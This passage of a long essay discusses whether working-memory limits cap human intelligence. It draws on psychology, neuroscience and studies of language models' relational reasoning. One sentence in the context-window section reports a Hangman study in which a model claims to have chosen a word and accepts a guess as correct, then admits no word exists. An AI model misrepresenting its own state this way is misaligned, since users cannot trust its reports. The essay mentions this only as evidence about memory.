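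The British philosopher Colin McGinn calls this *cognitive closure*. A kind of mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn argued in 1989 that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He thought the explanation was natural and might be obvious to another kind of mind.

A supporter of universality would reply that rats fail because they cannot learn rules from instructions, whereas people can. Nobody can explain prime numbers to a rat, but a creature that understood consciousness could presumably try to explain it to us. This is a good reason to doubt that people are much like rats in this respect. But we might still not understand the explanation, because a person can follow the rules of an argument without grasping what it means. Physicists, for example, can use quantum mechanics to predict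 experiments very accurately, but they still disagree about what the world is like if the theory is true.

Examples are unlikely to settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. If such ideas exist, no person can describe one and show that it makes sense, so our failure to think of one is not evidence that there are none. Long failure to solve a problem is not strong evidence that the solution is beyond us either, since many problems were solved only after centuries.

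The neurologist Steven Novella discusses the same possibility in *Peak Intelligence* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2019). He suggests that people trying to understand quantum mechanics may be like a cat trying to understand calculus. He expects scientific progress to slow gradually as the remaining problems get harder, rather than stop suddenly, and thinks nobody can tell from the inside how far along this process we are. He also points out that human abilities can go far beyond what they evolved for. Our hands, for example, can play the piano. If Novella is right, the history of science would look much the same whether or not some ideas were beyond our understanding, at least for a very long time.

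### Storing and relating

Towell's more specific objection applies directly to Chollet's remark about tools. A notebook stores items but does not relate them. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still think about the connections among only a few at a time. Towell concludes that people cannot see a pattern that exists among all 500 variables but not among any seven, even if their notes are perfect.

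One person's experience suggests that notes can make up for a good deal of lost working memory. In an online discussion of these arguments, a stroke survivor described coping well with simple problems but losing track as soon as one step depended on another. About two weeks into recovery, this person thought of making lists and immediately felt enormously more intelligent. This is only an anecdote, and a stroke may damage several abilities together. The account fits both sides of the argument, because losing working memory made thinking much harder and writing things down restored part of what was missing.

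Towell is right that storing and relating are different, but he draws the line between them too sharply. Some tools help people relate things. A table of a thousand measurements means little to most readers, but if someone plots them on a graph, anyone can see whether they form a straight line or a curve. The graph turns a question about numbers into one about shapes, which people can answer by looking. This works well for two or three variables, but nobody knows how to draw a picture that does the same for 500.

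Towell himself thinks that the unconscious mind can learn very complex patterns, and that people experience the results as hunches. His example is an experienced mechanic who "just knows" that an engine is about to fail. He treats such hunches as a sign that working memory is too small for the reasons to become conscious. If he is right, people already have another way round the limit, although it takes long experience and they cannot check how they reached the answer. He gives no evidence that these hunches involve more variables than a person could handle consciously, and the mechanic's may come from learned chunks, like a chess master's sense of a good move.

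Computers can relate 500 variables, and the universality thesis allows people to use computers as external memory. But if the computer also finds the pattern, as AlphaFold does with proteins, the person gets the answer without relating the variables. Chollet could still say that people with tools can do whatever machines can, but if the tools include the machines, this is true of everyone and isn't evidence about human intelligence.

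### Five switches among 500

Towell's claim about invisible patterns is precise enough to test with an invented example. Suppose a building has 500 light switches and one lamp. Five of the switches work like the pair at the top and bottom of a staircase, so flipping any one of the five always changes whether the lamp is on. The other 495 do nothing. The lamp is off when all the switches are down, so it is on whenever an odd number of the five are up. Mathematicians call this rule *parity*. Nobody knows which five switches matter, but a caretaker has kept a log. Each entry records the positions of all 500 switches, which were set at random, and whether the lamp was on.

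Knowing the positions of four of the five switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. Suppose two of the four are up. If the fifth is up as well, the lamp is on, and if it is down, the lamp is off, and both are equally likely. A person who compares the lamp with single switches, or with every group of two, three or four, will find no connection, however long the log is. Even knowing 499 of the switches is useless if the missing one is among the five. Chunking doesn't help either, because no smaller group of switches shows a connection with the lamp that would make it worth remembering. This is the kind of pattern Towell has in mind, though with his figure of seven places the example would need eight switches.

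Once someone knows which five switches matter, the problem is easy. Turing's clerk starts with the word "off", looks at the five switches one at a time, and changes the word to its opposite whenever a switch is up. The final word is the answer. The clerk has to remember only the current word, "on" or "off", which is one bit of information. So a person can work out an outcome that depends on five things in combination without thinking about all five together.

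Finding the rule is another matter. The number of ways to choose five switches from 500 is

$$\binom{500}{5} = \frac{500 \times 499 \times 498 \times 497 \times 496}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 255{,}244{,}687{,}600$$

A clerk who tested one group per second, day and night, would need about 8,000 years to try them all. A larger working memory would not help much. A mind that could relate five switches at once would recognise the right group when it got there, but it would still have to go through the others first. A computer that tested a billion groups per second would finish in about four minutes.

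A much better method is to combine entries from the log, which needs only paper. To combine two entries, the clerk keeps only the switches that were up in exactly one of them, and counts the lamp as on if it was on in exactly one. The following log comes from a smaller building with three switches, A, B and C.

| Entry | Switches up | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | on |
| 2 | B and C | on |
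| 3 | A, B and C | off |

Entries 1 and 3 differ only in switch C, and the lamp was on in one and off in the other, so C must control the lamp. Comparing entries 2 and 3 in the same way shows that A also controls it. Combining entry 1 with the result for A leaves only B, with the lamp off, so B does nothing. The clerk has learned the effect of each switch even though nobody tried one by itself.

The same procedure, a form of linear algebra, works for 500 switches. It usually needs slightly more than 500 entries and around 20 million additions of single digits. A clerk who did one addition per second for eight hours a day would finish in about two years, and a computer would take a fraction of a second. Trying every group takes vastly more work but needs only about 50 entries, which would almost certainly rule out all groups but one.

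So people with notebooks can find the pattern, although Towell's argument implies that they can't. People with ordinary working memories invented linear algebra, which lets a clerk find a connection that no comparison of four switches would reveal. Here the method makes a larger working memory unnecessary and saves nearly all of the 8,000 years.

The method works only if the log contains no mistakes about the lamp, because the clerk combines hundreds of entries and a single error can spoil most of the results. If the caretaker had misread the lamp one time in ten, the method would fail, and nobody knows a comparably quick method for long parity rules that works despite such errors. The clerk also has to suspect that the rule is a parity. Five switches allow 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. Most are easier to notice than a parity, because the lamp is on slightly more often when a particular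 switch is up, and the clerk can start from there. But no equally neat procedure works for all of them.

The clerk could avoid most of this trouble by experimenting. Anyone allowed to touch the switches can flip them one at a time and, after 500 flips, know which five change the lamp. Much of science works this way, by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Researchers can't do this with the stars or with the history of an economy, so they have to rely on what has already happened.

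Towell and the supporters of universality therefore disagree about discovery. Once somebody has found a rule and written it down as steps, a small working memory is hardly an obstacle to using it. To find the rule, people need a problem with parts they can study separately, a method that someone has already invented, or the chance to experiment. The third premise is false for problems that offer one of these and may be true for the rest. It is hard to say how many problems are in the second group, because people tend to work on problems where they can make progress.

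### Universal but slow

Even if the universality thesis is true, speed and memory can make an enormous difference. A home computer from 1980 can in principle run the same programs as a modern data centre, if someone keeps adding storage to it. But it would finish tomorrow's weather forecast many years late.

The Foresight Institute's post also uses the clerk to argue that a given number of steps can produce only so much intelligence. If programs could improve without end, a person shuffling cards by hand could eventually think as quickly as any superintelligence, which is impossible. This seems right, but the limit applies to a given number of steps and not to the mind as a whole, so a machine that takes more steps per second can still be more capable. The argument also doesn't show how efficiently the human brain uses its steps.

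Supporters of universality often say that a faster mind with a larger memory would differ from ours only in degree. That difference can still put a discovery out of our reach in practice, because a person who lives for 80 years cannot do 8,000 years of work. Sometimes other people can help by sharing the task. Three thousand clerks working eight-hour shifts, so that a thousand were always on duty, could test all the groups of five switches in about eight years, because they can test each group separately. Sharing would not save time on a problem in which every step needs the result of the step before.

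## Why the limit is so low

Three thousand clerks can divide a search among themselves, but each can still hold only about four chunks in working memory at a time. The fourth premise of the working-memory argument is that this limit comes from features of human brains that other minds need not share. Whether the premise is true depends on why the limit is so low.

One possible explanation is that a larger working memory would be useful, but brains can't support one because they run on food, have to fit inside a skull and send signals slowly. Another is that a small working memory is an advantage, because a larger one would make any mind worse at something else, such as learning. A machine would escape the limit if the first explanation is right, but it might run into much the same limit as people do if the second is right.

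### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest. A newborn's brain uses 65%. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an article by the science writer Douglas Fox in Scientific American, describes the obstacles to a bigger or faster brain that would remain even if evolution or surgeons found a way to get a larger head through the birth canal.

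The first is food. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have between 20 and 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and these apes may spend eight hours a day foraging. Humans have 86 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed so many only because they learned to cook, which makes food easier to digest and releases more of its energy. She dates this to about 1.5 million years ago, around the time brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion. The timing is the weak part of her case, because the clearest remains of controlled fires are more recent.

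Wiring would limit larger brains even if food were plentiful. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. As brains get larger, their neurons move further apart, and signals take longer to travel along the axons, the fibres that connect them. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises its speed by only about 40%. Thick axons also take up room. If the bundle joining the two halves of the brain thickened enough to prevent any extra delay as the brain grew, it would push the halves further apart and cancel the gain in speed.

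Primates partly avoid this because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons, whereas doubling the mass of a rodent's brain would add only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Neurons cannot go on shrinking, though. They produce signals by opening tiny gates in their surface, called ion channels, and heat can open a gate at random. A neuron normally needs many gates to open together before it fires, so a few random openings make no difference. A very thin axon has so few gates that one random opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that this happens in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about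 six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer gates would open at random less often, but they would take more energy to open.

Evolution can only modify existing parts, whereas an engineer with this problem could look for a different material. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the biologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

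These particular constraints don't apply to machines. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles in that time, and a data centre can draw as much power as its owners can pay for. Chips have their own noise problem, because a single stray boron atom can change how a small enough transistor behaves, but that limit is independent of the one on axons.

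### From 86 billion neurons to four chunks

These constraints explain well why the brain is not bigger or faster, but not nearly as well why working memory is so small. The same brain stores tens of thousands of words, so keeping eight letters available instead of four seems a small addition. Hard thinking also adds little to the brain's energy use, which rises by at most a few per cent when a person starts a demanding task.

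In one study, Edward Bullmore and his colleagues used magnetic recordings to estimate how quickly signals travelled between brain areas in 29 healthy people. People with the fastest and most direct communication had the best working memory. According to Scientific American, large brains use direct long-distance connections sparingly. If working memory depends on these connections, the resources they require could partly explain why it is small. But 29 is a small sample, and people with healthier brains might have both faster signals and better memories. Even if the link is real, nobody has worked out what resources a fifth or sixth chunk would require.

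The energy explanation therefore relies on good measurements of brains and a guess about working memory. It may still be right, because every improvement to a brain draws energy from the same supply of food, and our ancestors may have gained little from a larger working memory if their problems usually had only a few parts.

### The first species to build a civilisation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that human intelligence is near the maximum. He suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent biological species that could have started a technological civilisation. Intelligence increased slowly among our ancestors, so the first species clever enough to farm, write and build machines would have begun to do so before evolution could make it much cleverer.

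Bostrom's argument is a good answer to the claim that evolution must have stopped at our level of intelligence because nothing better was possible, but it doesn't show that anything better is possible. When Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary became the first people known to have climbed above 8,800 metres, in 1953, they were less than 50 metres below the highest point on Earth. Being first past a threshold isn't evidence of how much room there is above it. The argument also concerns the typical member of the species, while the ceiling claim is about the most capable, who are already some way above the threshold.

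The dates cause another difficulty. Fossils from about 300,000 years ago show people with brains roughly as large as ours, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If those people were as intelligent as we are, our species spent most of its history at the human level without starting a civilisation or getting much cleverer. Climate, or the slow build-up of knowledge, may explain the delay better than intelligence does. Such a long period without much gain in intelligence would also suggest that evolution had reached a level where the drawbacks of a bigger brain matched the benefits, as the cost explanation predicts. But brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and the brain's shape kept changing, so people may have become more intelligent without their brains growing.

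### Learning from a handful of cases

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev has proposed that a small working memory is useful in itself, because it helps people notice which things go together. For example, a farmer wondering whether dark clouds over a hill bring rain cannot keep hundreds of past days in mind, and so judges from the few he remembers. Kareev argued in *Through a narrow window* (1995) that a small sample like this usually makes a real correlation look stronger than it is, and so easier to notice.

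Small samples overstate a positive correlation more often than they understate it, because a correlation cannot be greater than 1. If the true correlation is 0.56, a sample can be too high by at most 0.44 but too low by much more. A few samples come out far too low, and more than half come out too high (about 56% with samples of five). The effect is stronger in smaller samples, so Kareev concluded that a limited working memory may act as an "amplifier" that keeps people from missing strong relationships. He suggested that this might be why young children pick up such relationships quickly.

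*Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000) applied the idea to things that either happen or don't, like rain. For correlations above 0.5, samples of five to nine were the most likely to exaggerate the correlation. This matches Miller's seven, but the real capacity is nearer four, so the match may be another coincidence of the kind Miller warned about.

*Through a Narrow Window* (Kareev, Lieberman and Lev, 1997) tested the theory on people. One experiment compared 112 participants with different working-memory capacities, and another gave 144 participants samples of different sizes. Participants with less capacity or smaller samples thought the correlation was stronger and made more accurate predictions.

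*Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp, 2006) considers another reason people with less working memory might do better, which is that they make simpler predictions. If rain follows dark clouds on 70% of days, someone who predicts rain every time will be right 70% of the time. Someone who looks for a subtler pattern, and ends up predicting rain on a random 70% of those days, will be right only 58% of the time. Simpler predictions could more easily explain the experiment that compared people than the one in which the researchers chose the sample sizes.

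### False alarms

Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that Kareev had considered only cases where a correlation existed. Small samples also produce strong correlations between unrelated things. A farmer who remembers only five days may wrongly conclude that rain follows visits from a relative.

Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, had already simulated both cases, one with a true correlation of 0.56 and one with none. They assumed that a person decides two things go together whenever the correlation in the sample, positive or negative, is stronger than some threshold. The standard formula for sample correlations gives these results for two of their thresholds.

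| Threshold | Cases remembered | Detects the real correlation | False alarm when there is none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 28% | 10% | 18 points |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12% | 0.5% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 65% | 39% | 26 points |
| 0.5 | 10 | 63% | 14% | 49 points |

A person who remembers five cases does better than one who remembers ten with the strict threshold, but far worse with the lower one. Anderson and Doherty found the same pattern, with the small sample doing better at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 and worse at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

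Someone with ten cases can also lower the threshold to about 0.54. They would then have false alarms 10% of the time, as often as someone with five cases and a threshold of 0.8, but would detect the real correlation 56% of the time instead of 28%. A mind that can hold ten cases can also choose to use only five. So a small capacity helps only those who are stuck with a threshold that is too strict.

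In *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), Kareev replied that the losses and gains from all the outcomes justify his analysis, and that his critics had not separated strong correlations from weak ones. Missing a strong connection can be much worse than imagining one, for instance if the question is whether a berry is poisonous. But that is a reason to lower the threshold, and with a lower threshold a larger memory is an advantage.

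*The effect of working memory capacity limitations* (2007), by Sorel Cahan and Yaniv Mor, reports a further problem. A limited capacity makes correlations look stronger to some people and weaker to others, depending on which cases they happen to remember. The weakening is greater on average, and the difference grows as capacity shrinks. Their *Dysfunctional implications of narrow window theory* adds that some people will miss strong correlations entirely while others take negligible ones seriously.

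Kareev's effect is real, but it is a poor explanation of why working memory is small. It is an even weaker reason to expect a small working memory in a machine, since programmers can set the machine's threshold wherever they like.

### Why sharing makes learning quick and multitasking hard

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen make a better case for the design explanation in *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control* (2021). They start from how few demanding tasks people can do at once. Hardly anyone, for example, can add up a bill while composing a letter. Billions of neurons work at the same time, so a shortage of neurons seems an unlikely reason. Musslick and Cohen suggest that the limit comes from using the same internal codes, or *representations*, for many tasks.

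Suppose a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink. The person can respond to the colour or the word, by speaking or by pressing a button, which makes four tasks. Now suppose the person has to say the colour and press the button for the word at the same time. Even though these two tasks use different information and different parts of the body, they will interfere with each other if the brain has one code for the colour and one for the word, each connected to both the voice and the fingers. The voice and the fingers will then each get "green" from the colour and "red" from the word.

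A brain could avoid this by learning a separate code for each of the four tasks, but it would then have to learn to tell red from green twice, once for speaking and once for pressing buttons. The waste grows quickly with the number of tasks. Ten kinds of information and ten kinds of response make a hundred possible tasks, which need a hundred separate codes but only ten shared ones. With shared codes, whatever a person learns about colours in one task immediately helps with the other nine colour tasks. But in the simplest network of this kind, shared codes allow only one task at a time, while separate codes would allow ten.

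So a learner that easily applies old knowledge to new tasks will tend to be bad at doing several tasks at once. Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues found this trade-off in simulations of small neural networks. Even a modest amount of sharing kept the number of tasks a network could do at once low, and making the network larger did little to raise it. The last result matters most for the fourth premise, because it suggests that more hardware would not remove the limit.

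The account also fits what happens with practice. People learning to drive can barely hold a conversation at the wheel, but once they are experienced they can talk easily. Musslick and Cohen think that long practice gradually gives a task its own codes, so people start with the arrangement that is quick to learn and later, for a few common tasks, develop the one that is quick to use.

Their theory is about doing tasks, however, so applying it to the working-memory argument, which is about holding and relating items, takes a further step. A person who remembers the colours of four squares presumably uses the same code for colour four times and has to keep track of which colour belongs to which square. That would produce the confusions between items that the interference account predicts. The step is plausible, but neither the theory nor the resources that axons require would predict a limit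 of four.

### Whether every mind has to make trade-offs

Some writers go further than Musslick and Cohen and claim that trade-offs rule out superintelligence altogether. In the 2017 essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that whatever makes a brain or a network better at some problems makes it worse at others. The "no free lunch" theorem inspired this principle, but the theorem counts every possible problem equally, so Hoel relies mainly on a comparison with evolution instead. Anyone can describe an organism that is hardier than a tardigrade, multiplies faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas, but no such organism could exist. Hoel thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and tells funny stories.

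Kelly makes a similar claim in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He calls "you cannot optimize every dimension" an engineering maxim and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum.

An online reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that a mind cannot be the best at everything, but argues that many of the compromises in human brains come from being an organism. People need to digest food, fight off disease and get on with their neighbours, and some of their biases probably exist because being likeable was often more useful than being right. A designer who wanted only good reasoning could drop all of that before giving up anything that matters for reasoning. A machine might also make its trade-offs temporary. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a program could switch between settings to suit the task, while people are stuck with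 the balance they have.

The reply's other main point is that human abilities tend to go together. If every gain in memory reduced imagination, people with good memories should be less imaginative, but people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, a pattern known as the general factor. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because some people may have healthier brains that do everything better, even if each brain has to divide its resources. Similarly, people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because some people have more money, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car.

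A trade-off is also binding only for something that is already as good as it can be. Phone designers have to balance weight against battery size, but an ordinary phone today has a better camera, a sharper screen and more storage than any phone from 2007. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, makes this point about brains on its website. The human brain works much better than other primates' brains in a very wide range of environments, including the Moon, which had no part in its evolution.

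In a note later added to *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, Hoel concedes that single AI systems can now do well at many tasks, and says he expects AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. His principle may well hold at the limits of what any mind can do, but neither he nor Kelly gives evidence that people are close to those limits. The online reply admits that nobody knows where the limits for machines lie.

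### A mind made of something else

The two explanations have different implications for machines. If the limit comes from the resources neurons require, a machine without neurons should be able to hold and relate far more than four things, given enough hardware. If it comes from sharing codes, any machine that learns in the same general way should have part of the limit, however much hardware it has.

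A machine could ease the second kind of limit in two ways that people cannot. It could practise for the equivalent of thousands of years and so develop separate codes for far more tasks than a person has time to master. It could also run many copies of itself, each doing one thing. Copies work well for separate tasks, but relating ten variables in one step is a single task. The copies would have to pass their partial results to one another, and something would have to combine them.

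Storing many items doesn't have to cause confusion between them. A spreadsheet can hold a million numbers without mixing them up, because each has its own cell. But a spreadsheet doesn't learn, and nobody has shown how far a mind could combine this kind of separate storage with the ability to apply old knowledge to new problems.

Only the design explanation could help a defender of the ceiling claim, because it connects the human limit to the limits of other minds. The defender would have to show that the best balance between learning and multitasking is the same for every mind, which seems unlikely. The best balance for a person depends on having perhaps twenty years to learn, a great variety of tasks and little chance to practise most of them. A machine with a thousand times as much experience would have less need to share its codes, so its best balance would probably allow more than four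 items.

Studying brains alone cannot show which explanation is right, because every brain both runs on food and learns by reusing what it knows. Artificial neural networks also reuse what they learn, but they have no skull or metabolism. If they also make errors when they have to keep a handful of items apart, limits on energy and skull size cannot be the whole reason.

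## Whether AI models have a working-memory limit of their own

Language models are artificial neural networks trained to predict text, so researchers can use them to test the fourth premise on something other than a brain. They have plenty of storage. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take as input at one time, measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Google offered a window of a million tokens in 2024, and several leading models now have windows of about that size. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which is more than *War and Peace* contains.

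The model's 750,000-word context window may be more like a book open on a desk than like a person's working memory, which holds four chunks. A reader with *War and Peace* open can look up any sentence but can't think about all of them together. Researchers can't infer from the window's size how much the model has in mind at once, so they have to test how much of the text it can use in a single step.

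### How a model uses its context window

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its window, representing what it has worked out by that point in the text. The list passes through a fixed series of layers, often dozens, and each layer adds something to it. Part of what each layer adds comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Suppose a story mentions that the key is in the blue box, and a page later someone goes to fetch the key. Attention scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes the tokens' information according to those shares. If "blue" gets most of the total, the model can predict which box the character will open.

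Text in the context window doesn't fade with time, but a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it has to produce the next token. It can go further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, as Turing's forgetful clerk does. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write out their work at length before they answer.

Language models can easily remember a list. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4, scored close to the maximum on memory tasks taken from experiments on people. To get results more like people's, the researchers had to add an artificial bottleneck based on the four-chunk limit and make the model answer only from what it had stored there.

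Models do much worse when they have to remember something they have not written down. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it has thought of a seven-letter word, accepts A as a correct guess and shows where it goes. When the player asks it to be honest, it admits that there is no word. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 150 trials on 17 models with tasks of this kind. In one, the model has to think of four numbers, set the first aside, shuffle and discard the others, and then say what the first one was. A person with an ordinary working memory could do this, and in principle a model could too, because attention can reach its internal results at earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. The Hangman failure may therefore mean only that the model never chose a word.

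### Matching letters

A letters-only version of the *n*-back task is a better test of whether models confuse the things they hold. The participant compares each letter with the one *n* places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to an early version of ChatGPT and concluded that its capacity was about three, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that the model had instead lost track of the task. Weak models made the mistakes expected of someone doing a different version, such as 1-back instead of 3-back. GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and drift as its errors accumulated.

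Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 freely available models and removed most of this problem. The prompt gave the correct answer for every earlier letter, so mistakes could not accumulate, and the models' answers best fitted a wrong version of the task in only 14 of 90 cases. The models still got worse as *n* increased. The table below converts Gong's scores for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, into the percentage of right answers they would imply if matches and non-matches were equally common and the model favoured neither answer.

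| *n* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 98% | 89% | 79% | 74% | 72% |
| With the other letters partly erased | | 93% | 95% | 85% | |

Most false alarms came from near misses. In 2-back, for example, the last letter of R, T, K, R repeats the letter three places back, not two, so the right answer is "no match". The typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that were off by one place in this way, and for 4% of other non-matching letters.

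Gong looked inside the models and found little sign that their errors come from attention too blurred to pick out the right position. When a model missed a real match, the parts of it that mattered most for the task were usually attending to the right letter. A simple statistical test on the model's internal activity could also tell true matches from near misses almost perfectly, even in most cases where the model got the answer wrong. The model therefore had the information but failed to use it. Sharpening attention hardly helped. But when Gong partly erased the identity of every letter except the relevant one, performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons. This is good evidence that the other letters were interfering, though the method can't serve as a remedy because the experimenter has to know in advance which letter matters.

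This resembles the interference account of human working memory, in which people still have the items but confuse which belongs where. Gong also showed that the confusion is avoidable by training tiny two-layer networks on *n*-back alone, which performed almost perfectly for every *n* from 1 to 6. One layer can fetch the letter from *n* places back, and the next can compare it with the current one. All 15 of the larger models had at least six layers, so presumably they had enough for this method but had not learned it. They are also small by current standards, and none could write down the last few letters before answering. A leading model that could do so might do the task easily.

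### Why pairs are easier than triples

In *n*-back, a model needs only one earlier letter to answer each question. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that require combining information from all over a text. It measures how much information from before any given point in the text is needed after it. In the paper's simplified version of a language model, the model can summarize the first part in up to *a* bits, without knowing what comes next. Once it has the second part, it can also pick out up to *b* tokens from the first, but it has to judge each token separately. A problem is easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for texts of any length, and hard if they have to grow with the text.

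Suppose a list of numbers below 100 ends in 37, and the question is whether adding one earlier number would give a multiple of 100. Only 63 would work, so the model can look for it. Now suppose the question is whether adding *two* earlier numbers would give a multiple of 100. A 41 helps only if the list also contains a 22, so the model cannot tell from the 41 alone whether it matters. Schnabel and colleagues proved that the first problem is easy in their sense and the second is hard. (In the proof, the range of numbers grows with the list, so no short summary can record which ones have appeared.) The first problem relates two numbers and the second relates three, which is the kind of difference that relational complexity measures.

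They then tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without letting them write out intermediate steps. Most did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, their accuracy fell as the input grew, and with 200 items even the large models did no better than guessing. The same thing happened with more realistic material. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. They also had trouble finding the last variable's value when they had to follow two chains of variables in computer code, where each variable takes its value from an earlier one.

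Some of the hard problems need very little information. To decide whether a string of 200 binary digits has more ones than zeros, the first part only has to pass on a running count, which fits into eight bits. Schnabel and colleagues infer that models can reliably pass on only a small, fixed amount of information, despite their size. They don't know why, but suggest that the limit might be useful, because a model that keeps less exact detail may be better at applying what it has learned to new text. If so, this would resemble the reason Musslick and Cohen give for the human limit on multitasking.

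Models do better when they can write out their working. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a model which writes notes needs to pass on only two bits and three tokens at each step to solve any problem a computer can solve, though it may need an impractical number of steps. In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine one step at a time. In the experiments, about 250 words of working helped ordinary models modestly. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no limit on their working, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes writing more than 10,000 tokens. Supporters of the universality thesis would expect this, but these problems have known procedures, such as counting, so success on them doesn't show that notes are enough for discovery.

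### Four, five and six variables

A group based at Harvard tested relational complexity more directly in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 number puzzles similar to the matrix puzzles in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a grid or a block of numbers with one missing, and the model chooses from eight answers, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

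| Variables, by the researchers' count | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | All the numbers are the same, or each is a fixed amount more than the one before | almost perfect |
| 4 | Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 56–64% on small puzzles, 77–87% on large ones |
| 5 | Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 41–50% on small puzzles, 53–64% on large ones |
| 6 | Each number is the remainder when the sum of its neighbours is divided by 7 | about 12% |

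These results look much like the human ones, though the resemblance is probably weaker than it seems. Halford's participants got worse between three variables and four and could only guess with five, while the models got worse at four and five and could only guess with six. But nobody gave these puzzles to people, and the researchers count variables differently from Halford, who would also count the total. By his method, adding five numbers isn't a complex relation, because a person can add them one at a time and keep a running total. The hard part of these puzzles is finding out which numbers to add.

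The puzzle with six variables also has a different kind of rule. In the other puzzles, large numbers tend to go with large totals, so knowing some of the relevant numbers gives a solver a clue to the answer. The six-variable rule takes a remainder, which removes such clues, just as knowing the positions of four switches doesn't help with the five-switch lamp. The models might have failed with fewer variables too if the rule had been of this kind.

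The models did better on larger puzzles when the number of variables stayed at four or five, presumably because those puzzles contained more examples of the rule. If the models had simply been running out of storage, the extra numbers should have made them do worse. Raising the limit on written working from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 improved scores by only two or three percentage points. This suggests that notes don't always help, although o3 sometimes needed over 10,000 tokens for much simpler problems.

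The Harvard group found a steeper fall in accuracy on a biology task. The model had to say which species in a family tree had independently acquired the same genetic sequence. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25, but an answer counted as right only if it named all of them. A model that judged each species separately and was right 77% of the time would get all four right in 35% of cases and all 25 right in about 0.1%. So the fall doesn't prove that there is a limit on how many species a model can relate at once.

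Models do better on chains of relations because they can follow each chain one link at a time. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on problems in ordinary English at the third and fourth levels of complexity. It did worse on some abstract versions, with about 76% accuracy at the fourth level. The people in the study did only the third level and got 50% to 91% right, depending on the version.

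Some evidence also suggests that models can represent larger relations internally. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) used prompts that linked three, four, five or six items in a single relation, and found patterns in the models' internal activity that matched the number of items. But Gong's results show that a model can have information without using it.

### The workspace inside Claude

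Some neuroscientists think that the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in many specialised systems, and that a small *global workspace* makes selected information available to all of them. They think people use this workspace for deliberate reasoning. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in the company's Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. They then looked for these patterns while the model was doing something else.

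For example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared in its middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence. Such patterns accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but its reasoning relied heavily on them. When the researchers removed the strongest ones, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions that required two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, which suggests that the written text partly replaced the workspace.

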